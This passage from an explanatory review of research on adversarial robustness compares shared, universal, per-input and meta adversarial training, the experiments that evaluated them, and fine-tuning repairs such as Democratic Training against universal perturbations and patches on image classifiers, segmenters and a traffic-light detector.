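### Street scenes and the price of sharing

Semantic segmentation assigns a label, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Mummadi and colleagues tested both training methods on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They reduced the images to 1,024 by 512 pixels, which still leaves an attacker more than half a million labels to change per image. In the main test, the attacker tried to make the network output the same false street scene for every image, and succeeded if 95% of the pixels got the false scene's label.

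Segmentation quality is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over the classes. The undefended network, an FCN-8, had an IoU of 49.3%. Mummadi and colleagues chose a setting for each training method that kept IoU at about 45%. Per-input training used ε = 8 and λ = 0.5, while shared training could use ε = 30 and λ = 0.7, with all five images of a batch in one heap.

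The next table gives the smallest perturbation that succeeded against each network. An untargeted attack succeeded if it made 95% of the pixel labels wrong. The undefended network's value for per-input attacks follows from Mummadi and colleagues' statement that per-input training raised that value by a factor of 4.

| Attack | Undefended | Per-input training | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
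| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-input, targeted | about 2.8 | 11 | 5.9 |

Sharing helps far more here than in image classification. To succeed against shared training, a universal perturbation must be about 1.8 times as large for targeted attacks and 1.9 times as large for untargeted ones as against per-input training with nearly the same IoU. A perturbation of size 111.7 can shift a pixel value by almost half its full range. It dominates the picture and visibly contains parts of the false scene.

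The evidence is more limited than for classification because it comes from one network per method. Mummadi and colleagues judged that testing a full range of settings would take too much computation, and they tested the universal perturbations on only 16 images. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but other settings of ε and λ could narrow it.

When the attacker can compute a perturbation for each image, the network trained on shared perturbations is only about half as robust as the one trained on per-input perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues argue that this is because a shared perturbation cannot erase the particular edges of each image it is applied to, so the network rarely trains on images with such details erased.

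This loss is acceptable if the attacker must choose a single perturbation in advance, as with a sticker on a camera lens. If the attacker can alter each frame after seeing it, per-input training is better, even though it leaves the network more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

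## How does meta adversarial training learn where attacks should start?

Meta adversarial training stores a large collection of perturbations and starts short attacks from them. After each attack, the trainer moves the stored perturbation part of the way towards the result. This update rule comes from meta-learning, the study of how to make learning itself faster. Metzen and colleagues designed the method so that a few gradient steps are enough to find a strong perturbation. Shared adversarial training also takes only a few steps, but it starts from random noise on every batch.

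### Learning a starting point with Reptile

A network that has to learn a new task from a few examples does better if it starts from suitable weights. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, look for starting weights φ that do well after k training steps on a randomly drawn task τ:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[L_\tau\big(U_\tau^k(\phi)\big)\Big]$$

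Here L_τ is the loss on task τ, and U_τ^k(φ) is the weights after k steps from φ. The objective includes only the loss after those steps, so φ itself may perform badly.

Their simplest example uses sine waves. Each task is to reproduce one wave of random height and phase from ten points on it. The waves average to zero, so a network trained on all of them jointly learns to output zero, which doesn't help it learn any particular wave. A network with meta-learned starting weights also outputs about zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points, it closely matches the new wave, even away from those points.

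An earlier method, MAML, finds such weights by computing how the loss after k steps depends on φ. This means differentiating through all the steps, which takes a lot of time and memory. Nichol and colleagues' method, Reptile, avoids that computation. It draws a task, takes k ordinary training steps from φ to reach new weights φ̃, and moves φ a fraction η of the way there:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\,(\tilde\phi - \phi)$$

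Reptile and MAML performed similarly in tests where a network had to learn new image classes from one or five examples each. Researchers still choose Reptile, as in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), because it performs about as well as MAML with less computation.

It is not obvious why such a simple rule works. With k = 1, it is the same as ordinary training on the average loss, which fails on the sine waves. For more steps, Nichol and colleagues derive an approximation that holds when the step size α and the number of steps are small. Averaged over tasks, it is

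$$\frac{\phi - \tilde\phi}{\alpha} \;\approx\; k\,\nabla L \;-\; \frac{k(k-1)\,\alpha}{4}\,\nabla\,(g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at φ for two different batches from the same task. The first term lowers the average loss. The second raises the inner product g₁ · g₂, which is large when the two gradients point the same way, so that a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other. This term is zero for k = 1 and grows with the number of steps.

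Another explanation is geometric. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) summarises it as gradient descent on the distance between the starting point φ and the tasks' solutions. If φ is close to every solution, it takes only a few steps to reach any of them. Nichol and colleagues call this argument informal and trust the approximation above much more.

### The algorithm

Metzen and colleagues apply Reptile to the pixels of a perturbation instead of the weights of a network. The attacks before and after a weight update are closely related tasks, so a good starting point for one should also work for the next. They call the stored starting point a meta-perturbation, or a meta-patch if it is a patch. Their main experiments use patches on Tiny ImageNet.

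Before training, the trainer creates P = 1,000 meta-patches, five for each of the 200 classes. Each one has a fixed target class and starts as a training image from that class, shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The trainer also gives each patch a fixed step size α, drawn between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

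Training then repeats four steps for each image x with true label y:

1. The trainer draws F = 5 meta-patches at random, each with a random position in the image, and runs the image through the network with each of them. The patch and position with the highest loss go on to the next step.
2. Starting from a copy of this meta-patch, the trainer takes K = 5 attack steps towards its target class, without changing the image or the position.
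3. The trainer pastes the resulting patch into the image and updates the weights to lower the loss for the true label.
4. The trainer moves the stored meta-patch a fraction η = 0.25 of the way towards the resulting patch.

If μ is the meta-patch and c its target class, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\delta^{(0)} = \mu, \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big[\delta^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x \oplus \delta^{(k)}, c)\big)\Big]$$

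$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta\,\big(\delta^{(K)} - \mu\big)$$

where x ⊕ δ is the image with the patch pasted in and Π clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for the label c, which makes the network more likely to answer c. For perturbations of the whole image, the trainer adds δ instead of pasting it, and Π enforces the limit ε.

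The trainer processes 128 images at a time. If it selects the same meta-patch for several of them, it averages the resulting patches before step 4. The finished network is an ordinary classifier that doesn't need the meta-patches. Metzen and colleagues also don't test with them, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is.

### Keeping the collection varied

Universal adversarial training uses a single perturbation, which can get stuck at a local optimum. Storing many patches addresses this problem. Metzen and colleagues expect at least one such optimum per class, the perturbation that most strongly makes the network predict that class. They therefore recommend choosing the number of patches, P, roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

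The fixed targets prevent the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. Even a thousand untargeted patches could do so, since untargeted attacks tend to push many images towards one dominant class. Varying the step size also makes the patches more diverse, because large steps explore the whole range of possible patches while small ones refine a patch in detail. It also removes the need to tune α.

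Choosing the worst of F patches concentrates training on the network's current weaknesses. With 1,000 meta-patches and batches of 128, each patch is chosen about once every eight batches on average. If the patches had the same order of strength for every image, the strongest would be chosen about every 1.6 batches, and one in the middle of the ranking only about every 25. Once the network learns to resist the strongest patches, they fall in the ranking and others take their place.

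This also counteracts forgetting. The collection still contains a patch similar to the perturbation the network learned to resist. If the network becomes vulnerable to that perturbation again, the loss under the similar patch rises, so the trainer selects it more often. The patch may not have been updated for many batches by then, but the attack steps can partly make up for that.

### One pixel, many images

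Suppose a pixel value in a meta-patch is 0.40 and the patch has a step size of 0.01. If all five attack steps raise the value, the attack ends at 0.45. The network trains on 0.45, while the stored value moves a quarter of the way:

$$0.40 + 0.25 \times (0.45 - 0.40) = 0.4125$$

If another image in the batch selects the same meta-patch and its attack lowers the value to 0.35, the two results average 0.40 and the stored value does not change. The network still trains on 0.45 in one image and 0.35 in the other.

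Each attack starts from the current stored value, so after many attacks that value equals its original value plus η times the sum of all the movements, apart from clipping. Movements that many images share accumulate in this sum, while those that differ from image to image largely cancel. A meta-patch can therefore become universal even though each attack uses only one image.

The fraction η controls how much of the variation between images enters the stored patch. Suppose 60% of images push a pixel value up by 0.05 and 40% push it down by 0.05, independently of each other. The next table shows the conditions needed for the stored value to rise by 0.25 on average.

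| η | Average rise per update | Updates needed | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.12 |

The random variation is as large as the rise when η = 1 and half as large when η = 0.25, but the patch then needs four times as many updates. At one update every eight batches, 100 updates take about 800 batches, or roughly one pass through Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images. A smaller η therefore filters out more of the peculiarities of single images, but the patch adapts more slowly as the weights change.

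### How it relates to universal adversarial training

Metzen and colleagues describe universal adversarial training as a special case of their method with K = 1 and η = 1. With one attack step and η = 1, the stored patch becomes exactly the result of that step, and the next attack starts from there. If there is also only one stored patch and no target class, the rule becomes

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x \oplus \delta, y)\big)\big]$$

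When the perturbation covers the whole image and α = ε, this update matches the one Shafahi and colleagues use, except that they average the gradient over a batch.

That exception matters when a batch contains more than one image. Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value are +5, −1 and −1 in three images. Universal adversarial training averages them to get +1 and raises the value by a full step α, so the image with the large gradient determines the direction. Meta adversarial training gives the images equal weight by taking a separate step for each, +α, −α and −α, and averaging the steps, which lowers the value by α/3. Separate steps therefore offer some protection against the winner-takes-all problem, which Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues addressed by capping the loss.

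The order of the steps also differs. Universal adversarial training updates the weights before it adjusts δ on the current batch, whereas meta adversarial training first adapts a patch to an image and then trains the network on that image with the adapted patch. Metzen and colleagues' algorithm therefore includes the basic idea of universal adversarial training as a special case, but not its exact procedure.

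Other settings give other known methods. With η = 0, F = 1 and random starting patches, nothing accumulates, so the method is essentially per-input adversarial training with patches. Metzen and colleagues used this setting for their per-input baseline.

### The bias from attacking one image at a time

Unlike stochastic PGD, meta adversarial training uses the same image and position for all K attack steps and for the weight update. The patch therefore fits that image better than a universal patch would, so the training loss overestimates the universal risk.

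If every attack started from the worst universal patch and its steps only raised the loss, the average training loss would lie between the universal risk and the adversarial risk. Training would then minimise an upper bound on the universal risk, as shared training does with its heaps. Real attacks start from imperfect meta-patches, so the training loss can fall below the universal risk.

Metzen and colleagues accept the bias because staying with one image reduces the variance of the attack steps. They expect only weak overfitting to the image when K is at most 10, and they expect the lower variance to outweigh it.

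The step size limits overfitting at least as much as K does. Half of the meta-patches have an α below about 0.003, so five steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.016, or about 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. Those patches can hardly adapt to a single image, so most of their damage must come from what the collection has already learned. At the other extreme, five steps with α = 0.1 can change a pixel value by half of the allowed range, so the patch can adapt a great deal to each image, much as in per-input training.

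Repeating one image also weakens the theoretical case for Reptile. Metzen and colleagues argue that meta-learning has an advantage over universal adversarial training because taking several steps captures higher-order derivatives of the loss. These are the source of the second term in Nichol and colleagues' approximation, which favours agreement between the gradients of different batches. When every step uses the same image, g₁ and g₂ are the same gradient, and their inner product is just its squared length. The term then favours starting patches from which the loss on that image changes steeply, whether or not the same change would affect other images. (The approximation is also for plain gradient steps, while the attack uses only the signs, so it applies loosely at best.)

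Nichol and colleagues think Reptile works because successive steps use different batches, but it still performed well in their tests when the batches overlapped heavily. Those batches contained more than 25 examples each, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a single image.

Two other parts of the algorithm do favour universal patches. It averages over many updates, and it chooses among F candidates before any attack steps, which selects for patches that are damaging without being adapted to the image. This matters because a universal attacker can't adapt the patch afterwards, and the sine-wave example shows that a starting point can be excellent for fast adaptation but useless on its own.

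### Which parts of the method matter

Metzen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, trained five networks for each variant and tested them against several universal patch attacks. Some attacks started from random noise, some from pieces of real images, and some from patches that had worked against the same network earlier in its training. Others allowed only smooth, low-frequency patterns. The universal accuracy in the next table is the lowest over all attacks, averaged over the five networks.

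| Variant | Universal accuracy | Most damaging kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53% | Smooth patterns |
| No fixed targets (untargeted) | 50% | Patches from earlier in training |
| η = 1 instead of 0.25 | 50% | Patches from earlier in training |
| F = 1 instead of 5 | 48% | Smooth patterns |
| K = 1 instead of 5 | 45% | Patches from earlier in training |
| Random instead of image-based starting patches | 23% | Smooth patterns |

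Clean accuracy was 58% or 59% in every case, so the variants differ almost entirely in robustness.

The starting content of the meta-patches has by far the largest effect. Networks trained with random starting patches kept 56% accuracy against attacks that also started from random noise, the same as with the full method. But their accuracy fell to 32% against attacks that started from pieces of images, and to 26% against attacks that started from smooth patterns. The meta-patches evidently stayed close to the kind of pattern they started from, so the networks learned little about other kinds.

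It is unclear how much of the full method's robustness comes from learning the starting points and how much from having good ones to begin with. Real images alone are not enough, since CutMix, which pastes pieces of other training images into each picture without attacking the network, left only 2% accuracy. The most informative test would keep the image-based patches fixed (η = 0) and still take five attack steps from them, but the main results table doesn't include it. The existing ablations don't rule out that fixed image patches would do nearly as well as learned ones.

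The loss of eight points with K = 1 is consistent with the idea that several steps improve meta-learning, but a weaker training attack is a simpler explanation. With the same step sizes, one step can move a patch only a fifth as far as five steps can. Setting η = 1 is not a clean test of meta-learning either, because a variant with η = 1 and K = 5 is still a form of Reptile. Nichol and colleagues began their own Reptile experiments with η = 1 and reduced it to zero during training.

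Three of the variants did worst against patches from earlier in training, which suggests forgetting. With η = 1, for example, accuracy was 55% or more under every attack that started afresh, but 50% under the old patches. Each update with η = 1 replaces the stored patch completely, so the patch retains less of what earlier images contributed. Fixed targets probably help in a similar way, by keeping the patches from drifting towards the same weakness and leaving the model untrained against others.

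Drawing five candidates (F = 5) gave better results than drawing one, but drawing ten brought no further improvement. With only five networks per variant, differences of two or three points between variants could partly be chance. However, more meta-patches, more attack steps and an η below 1 also consistently improved accuracy in Metzen and colleagues' learning curves.

### What it costs

Each weight update takes the same K + 1 pass pairs as per-input training, plus F forward passes to choose among the candidates. With K = 5 and F = 5, that is six pass pairs and five forward passes. If F = 1, there is only one candidate, so the selection pass is unnecessary and the two methods take the same amount of computation. Copying and averaging the meta-patches takes almost no time.

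On Tiny ImageNet, meta adversarial training took about two days, per-input training took about an hour less, and standard training took 11 hours. The one-hour difference fits F = 1 better than F = 5, because five forward passes per update would add about 12 hours even if each took only a third as long as an attack step.

The method therefore takes more than four times as long as standard training and is no faster than per-input training. It is fast only compared with running a full universal attack before every update, which would take about two months.

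Meta-patches take little memory. Each is 24 by 24 pixels, or 1,728 numbers, so the whole collection needs about 7 megabytes at four bytes per number. Whole-image perturbations for ImageNet would need about 3 gigabytes, with five for each of the 1,000 classes and 150,528 numbers in each perturbation. Each would also be used less often, on average once every 20 batches of 256 images instead of once every eight batches of 128, so the starting points would lag further behind the network.

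## Which of these defences survive strong attacks?

Of the three methods, only meta adversarial training kept most of its accuracy under strong universal attacks. In the main comparison, it classified 53% of images correctly under the worst patch found, while universal, shared and per-input training all fell below 10%. The gap is smaller for perturbations of the whole image. Metzen and colleagues both developed meta adversarial training and ran these tests, and their versions of the other methods were probably weaker than they could have been.

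### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, so high accuracy can mean that the network is robust or that the attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

Weak attacks overstate the robustness of some defences far more than others. When the attack's patches started from random noise, universal training kept 41% accuracy and meta training kept 56%. Stronger attacks lowered these figures to 9% and 53%, widening the gap from 15 points to 44. Universal training had also started its single patch from random noise, so the network had probably learned to resist the kind of patch that an attack reaches from that starting point.

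The attack's settings also matter. Metzen and colleagues found that when the attack started from random noise, very few combinations of settings did serious damage to models defended with per-input and shared training. An evaluator who tried only one combination would probably have concluded that both defences worked.

Masked gradients can also make a network look robust. A masked gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction, so an attack that follows it fails to find the damaging perturbations that exist. Shafahi and colleagues mention that training on one-step FGSM attacks can leave very small gradients near unmodified images.

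### The attack suite

Most of the attacks in the suite are versions of stochastic PGD, which raises the average loss on a fresh batch of images at every step. Each run takes 2,500 steps with 64 images per step, and the step size shrinks to 1% of its initial value. Metzen and colleagues tried seven initial step sizes, from 0.0001 to 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, each with momentum values of 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Momentum sets how much of the earlier steps' direction carries over into the next step. High momentum averages out differences between batches but makes the attack slower to change direction.

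They also varied the attack's starting point. Besides random noise, they used real images, shrunk or cropped to the size of the patch. For perturbations of the whole image, they instead scaled the pixel values down to fit the size limit. The attack can check many images and start from the one that already causes the highest loss.

Another version of the attack passes the perturbation through a low-pass filter before adding it to the image. The filter splits the perturbation into waves, removes those above a cutoff frequency and recombines the rest. The attack often did more damage with the filter, even though restricting the attacker can't make the best possible perturbation stronger. This was probably because the search was less likely to get stuck.

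The transfer attack tests for weaknesses that a network had earlier in its training. After every epoch, it refines the most damaging perturbation found so far against the current weights. Every five epochs, it also runs a fresh attack from random noise. Reusing old perturbations catches cases where one still works but a new search no longer finds it.

They added the Patch-RS attack to check for masked gradients. It uses random search instead of gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

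The results are each network's lowest accuracy under any of the gradient-based attacks, averaged over five training runs. This average can be lower than the average for any single kind of attack, because different attacks may work best on different networks.

### Universal patches

The main experiment used Tiny ImageNet and patches of 24 by 24 pixels. All networks had the same architecture and trained from scratch for 75 epochs.

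| Training | Lowest accuracy under gradient-based attacks | Accuracy under Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input | 6% | 22.9% |
| Shared | 6% | 25.5% |
| Universal | 9% | 26.7% |
| Meta | 53% | 56.9% |

Meta training did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 58% to 59%, compared with 55% for the same architecture after standard training. Training with patches may have acted as ordinary data augmentation, since the network had to recognise partly covered objects.

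If masked gradients explained the 53%, an attack that doesn't use gradients should have done more damage. Patch-RS, which doesn't use them, did less damage on all four kinds of network. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Patch-RS is also the weaker attack. Against the rival methods, it failed to find patches that lower accuracy by another 17 to 20 points, so it could have failed to find strong patches against meta training too.

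The most damaging patches often looked like objects. One patch caused a shared-trained network to classify a chimpanzee as a ladybug, and another caused it to predict "orange". A patch with the texture of a fire salamander had a similar effect on a network trained with universal training. The strongest patches for meta-trained networks had no recognisable content. In the examples Metzen and colleagues show, the object-like patches made for other networks didn't fool the meta-trained ones.

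Meta training also gave the highest accuracy for every patch size below 40 by 40 pixels, although the networks had trained only on 24 by 24 patches. A 40 by 40 patch covers 39% of the image, so even a perfect classifier would lose much of the information it needs.

### Perturbations of the whole image

In a second experiment, Metzen and colleagues trained and attacked networks with universal perturbations of up to 20/255, about twice the limit in most of the experiments on universal adversarial training.

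| Training | Clean | Random starts | Image starts | Low-pass filter | Transfer | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Per-input | 48% | 33% | 26% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Universal | 46% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| Meta | 48% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 39% | 39% |

All three defences help here, but each lowers clean accuracy by seven to nine points. Meta training again does best, with the same clean accuracy as per-input training and almost twice its accuracy under attack. Universal training does worst of the three, even though, unlike per-input training, it targets universal perturbations directly.

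The transfer attack was the most damaging for both universal and meta training. For universal training, it lowered accuracy by six points more than any attack that started from scratch. This fits the concern that a network trained on one changing δ becomes vulnerable again to perturbations from earlier in training.

Meta training was less robust than the other methods early in training and overtook them later. A short training run could therefore give the wrong ranking.

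In the patch experiment, meta training lost most of its robustness when the stored patches did not start from real images. Here, the stored perturbations started as random noise, yet meta training still beat per-input training by 18 points. This advantage must come from parts of the method other than the starting content, such as learning the perturbations or choosing the worst of several candidates.

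### Detecting traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues also tested whether the method works for object detection, where a network finds and labels objects in a scene. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on street scenes from the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 1,280 by 704, or 0.45% of the area. It never covered a traffic light, so it could cause errors only by changing how the detector interpreted the rest of the scene or by looking like a traffic light itself.

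The metric was mean average precision (mAP), which rises with the share of real objects that the detector finds and falls with false detections. Each attack ran for 4,000 steps, with four images per step. Some attacks maximised the full training loss, while others ignored false detections and focused on hiding real traffic lights. On unperturbed images, every detector had an mAP of 0.41.

| Training | Stored patches | Attack steps per update | Lowest mAP under attack |
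|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | | 0.09 |
| Universal | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Meta | 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Meta | 10 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Meta, image-based starting patches | 10 | 3 | 0.38 |

With one attack step, meta training is hardly better than universal training. Most of its advantage comes from taking three steps, and image-based starting patches add a little more. A version with one step and one stored patch did worse than universal training, with its mAP falling to 0.17 under the low-pass attack. This may be because meta training draws each patch's step size at random and then keeps it, so with a single patch, one unlucky draw affects the whole training run.

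The attacks mostly worked by producing false detections. Only the undefended detector missed many more traffic lights under attack, with its recall (the share of real lights found) falling to 0.37. Universal training kept recall at 0.45, slightly higher than meta training did. Under attack, a detector trained this way therefore fails mainly by reporting traffic lights that don't exist, which could make a car brake for no reason.

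Attacks on the best meta-trained detector began from different starting points but all converged on a similar red and cyan pattern, which hardly fooled it. This convergence suggests that the search was thorough, and the patches settled early enough that longer attacks would probably not have helped. The experiment did not test per-input or shared training.

### Was the comparison fair?

Metzen and colleagues ran each rival method as a configuration of their own algorithm, rather than using its original implementation, so that only the training attack differed. This makes the comparison more controlled, but the rivals' results then depend on how well the settings suit them. Step size matters most, and they write that they did not tune it extensively for the rivals.

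Per-input training used the same random step sizes as meta training, but many of them were too small for it. Small steps work in meta training because their effects accumulate in the stored perturbations, but they achieve almost nothing in per-input training, which starts again from noise every time. In the experiment with whole-image perturbations, half of the step sizes were below about 0.0014, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Five such steps change a pixel value by at most 0.007, or 9% of the size limit. Mummadi and colleagues used steps large enough to cross the whole allowed range. The per-input networks therefore trained largely on noise, and larger steps would probably have made them more robust.

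The problem applies less to shared training, which used steps of 0.2 against patches. Five such steps can move a pixel from any value to any other, yet accuracy still fell to 6%. Larger steps alone may therefore not be enough to resist patches.

Universal training had other disadvantages. Against whole-image perturbations, its update steps were about an eighth as large as in the original method. It also took only one attack step per update, while meta training took five, so it used much less computation.

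In the patch experiment, only meta training started its patches from real images. Without them, it reached 23%, which would cut its lead over universal training from 44 points to 14. Nobody has reported how much the other methods would gain from starting their patches the same way. The attack suite also starts some of its attacks from real images, the same kind of patch used in meta training.

Metzen and colleagues left shared training out of the comparison on whole-image perturbations because they found no stable settings for it. The method was designed specifically to improve on per-input training against this kind of attack, and they expected from the earlier results that it would do slightly better.

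Meta training's lead is probably still real. It appears in all three experiments, including the one where every method started from noise, and an 18-point difference over five runs is too large to be chance. The size of the lead is much less certain, because better tuning of the other methods could close part of the gap.

### Why the original papers report better results

Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. tested only perturbations that change the whole image, so the poor results on patches don't contradict their findings. But the methods don't extend to patches, at least with these settings.

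The contrast is sharper for whole-image perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 42.0% for AlexNet on ImageNet, while universal training kept only 17% on Tiny ImageNet. The wider range of attacks explains little of this gap, because random starts alone had already lowered accuracy to 23%. Perturbation size probably matters more, since Shafahi and colleagues used limits of 8 and 10, compared with 20 here. CIFAR-10 is also easier, with only ten classes, and the smaller update steps may have weakened the defence. The attack here was also more thorough, since the attacks that Shafahi and colleagues illustrate for their defended CIFAR-10 networks took only 400 steps.

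Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned networks that already worked well, included the clean loss in training and reported the best of many settings. Instead of accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, they gave the universal robustness radius, which is the size at which errors reach 75%. The two sets of results are closer by that measure than they look. Metzen and colleagues' per-input networks made errors on 79% of images at size 20, so their radius is probably a little under 20. On 200 ImageNet classes, the per-input networks of Mummadi and colleagues had radii of 20.2 after training at ε = 2 and 27.9 after training at ε = 10.

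Even this comparison is rough, because the 75% includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. A network with 48% clean accuracy already misclassifies 52% of images, so the attack only has to add 23 points to reach 75%, compared with 50 points for a network with 75% clean accuracy.

### Independent tests

A short search for work from 2022 to 2026 found no independent replication of the comparison, though one may exist. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' survey of defences describes meta adversarial training but reports no new tests of it.

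The closest independent result comes from Xu and Singh, who measured certified accuracy, the accuracy proven to hold under any allowed universal perturbation. Existing universal adversarial training methods reached 1.51%, compared with 35.62% for a method Xu and Singh designed for such proofs. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the older methods' accuracy under attack could be far higher than 1.51%.

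The gap arises from how such proofs work. A common technique replaces each pixel with an interval of possible values and computes the resulting interval for every layer's outputs. The proof succeeds if the true label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even for a robust network, unless training has kept them narrow.

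Other groups have tested per-input training against universal attacks, with mixed results. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned six networks with PGD, using at most 5% of the training data, and the networks then classified only 29.5% of attacked images correctly. TRADES, a variant of per-input adversarial training, reached 81.6% in the same study. Both methods lowered accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points. Because results vary this much within one family of methods, a single implementation of a competing method is weak evidence of how well that method could do. Sun and colleagues' main comparisons do not include universal, shared or meta training.

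Work on object detection has a similar gap. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) covers universal patches in driving scenes, but its defences are training with five-step PGD, with a one-step attack and with a pool of reused patches. Five-step training took five times as long as normal training, while reusing patches added almost no training time.

*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a benchmark of ready-made patches, so a first replication could use it to test a network without computing a new attack. High accuracy on these patches would still be weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker with access to the network's weights could compute a patch specifically for that network.

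Repeating the full patch experiment should also be feasible, because its code is public. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the code covers patches on Tiny ImageNet and was last updated in January 2021. Repeating the experiments with whole-image perturbations or traffic lights may require writing part of the code.

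## What other defences are there against universal perturbations?

A defender can also repair a trained network, add a component that cleans its inputs or internal features, or train a network so that its robustness can be proved. Repairs and cleaning components restore most of the accuracy lost to known perturbations, but they work less well when the attacker computes a new perturbation against the defended network. A proof covers every allowed perturbation, but networks trained to be provably robust are much less accurate on clean images.

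### Repairing a trained network

Democratic Training fine-tunes a finished network for a few minutes on a small set of clean images. Sun and colleagues based it on their finding that targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy of the deep layers, which means that a few neurons dominate. For a layer with activations a₁, a₂, …, the entropy H is:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

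In a layer of four neurons, the entropy H reaches its maximum of 1.39 when every p is 0.25. It drops to 0.17 when one neuron has a p of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for attacked ones.

They reasoned that a network would be harder to fool if it learned to classify images correctly even when a few features dominate. Fine-tuning repeats two steps for each batch:

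1. The trainer changes the pixels of each clean image in several gradient steps that lower the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer, and keeps the change within the limit ε.
2. The trainer updates the weights to lower λ times the loss on the altered images plus 1 − λ times the loss on the clean ones, using the true labels for both.

The method perturbs each image separately, as in per-input adversarial training, and never computes a universal perturbation. Its attack lowers the entropy instead of raising the loss, so it needs no target class, and the number of images it has to alter doesn't grow with the number of classes.

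An entropy step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, so the method is fast mainly because it uses little data. Sun and colleagues used at most 5% of the training set. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, the repair took from 7 minutes for GoogLeNet to 36 minutes for VGG-19, and averaged 19 minutes over seven networks.

### How well the repair holds up

Sun and colleagues tested the repaired networks with five targeted universal attacks. DF-UAP, stochastic PGD and SGA optimise the perturbation directly, GAP trains a generator, and LaVAN makes a patch that covers 2% of the image. The table gives averages over seven networks for DF-UAP and six for the others.

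| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair | Accuracy under attack after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 79.4% | 2.8% | 69.3% |
| Stochastic PGD | 49.7% | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| LaVAN | 60.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| GAP | 63.2% | 2.5% | 71.3% |
| SGA | 79.0% | 2.9% | 66.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by only about two points. However, these perturbations were computed on the original networks, so the table shows how well the repair blocks old perturbations, not how hard it is to find new ones.

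When Sun and colleagues ran DF-UAP again on six repaired networks, the new perturbations had an average success rate of 23.6%, about nine times that of the old perturbations on the same networks. The rate ranged from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on a ShuffleNet that recognises 101 kinds of object. Average accuracy was 48.6% under the new perturbations, compared with 66.5% under the old ones. The repair still helps, but by less than the earlier drop in success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% suggests.

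They also tried an attack that keeps the entropy high while pushing images towards the target class. It succeeded less than 1% of the time on the repaired ResNet-50. This test probably also used perturbations computed on the original network. Without the entropy term, the attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time, whereas a new attack on the repaired network reached 11.5%. A stronger test would attack the repaired network directly while keeping the entropy high.

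The method is weaker against untargeted attacks, where the average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate on VGG-19 fell only to 55.9%. In VGG-19, entropy did not clearly differ between clean images and images under untargeted attack, so the method's main assumption doesn't hold there.

Sun and colleagues compared Democratic Training with several other defences against targeted attacks. Two of the other defences fine-tuned the network using the attacker's target class, which a real defender wouldn't know. DensePure removes noise from several random versions of each image and takes a majority vote on the label.

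| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 69.3% | 2.8% | −2 points |
| Targeted PGD fine-tuning | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten precomputed perturbations | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 points |

The numbers for TRADES and DensePure are hard to reconcile with the rest. The six networks used in most of the comparisons had an average clean accuracy of about 81% before any defence. If TRADES lowered that by 11 points, to about 70%, its accuracy under attack would be higher than its clean accuracy. The averages may cover different sets of networks, in which case the table doesn't show how these two methods rank against Democratic Training.

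Two further defences limit the size of the network's internal feature vectors. They left attack success above 50%, but they target universal patches, which tend to produce unusually large feature vectors.

### Cleaning the image

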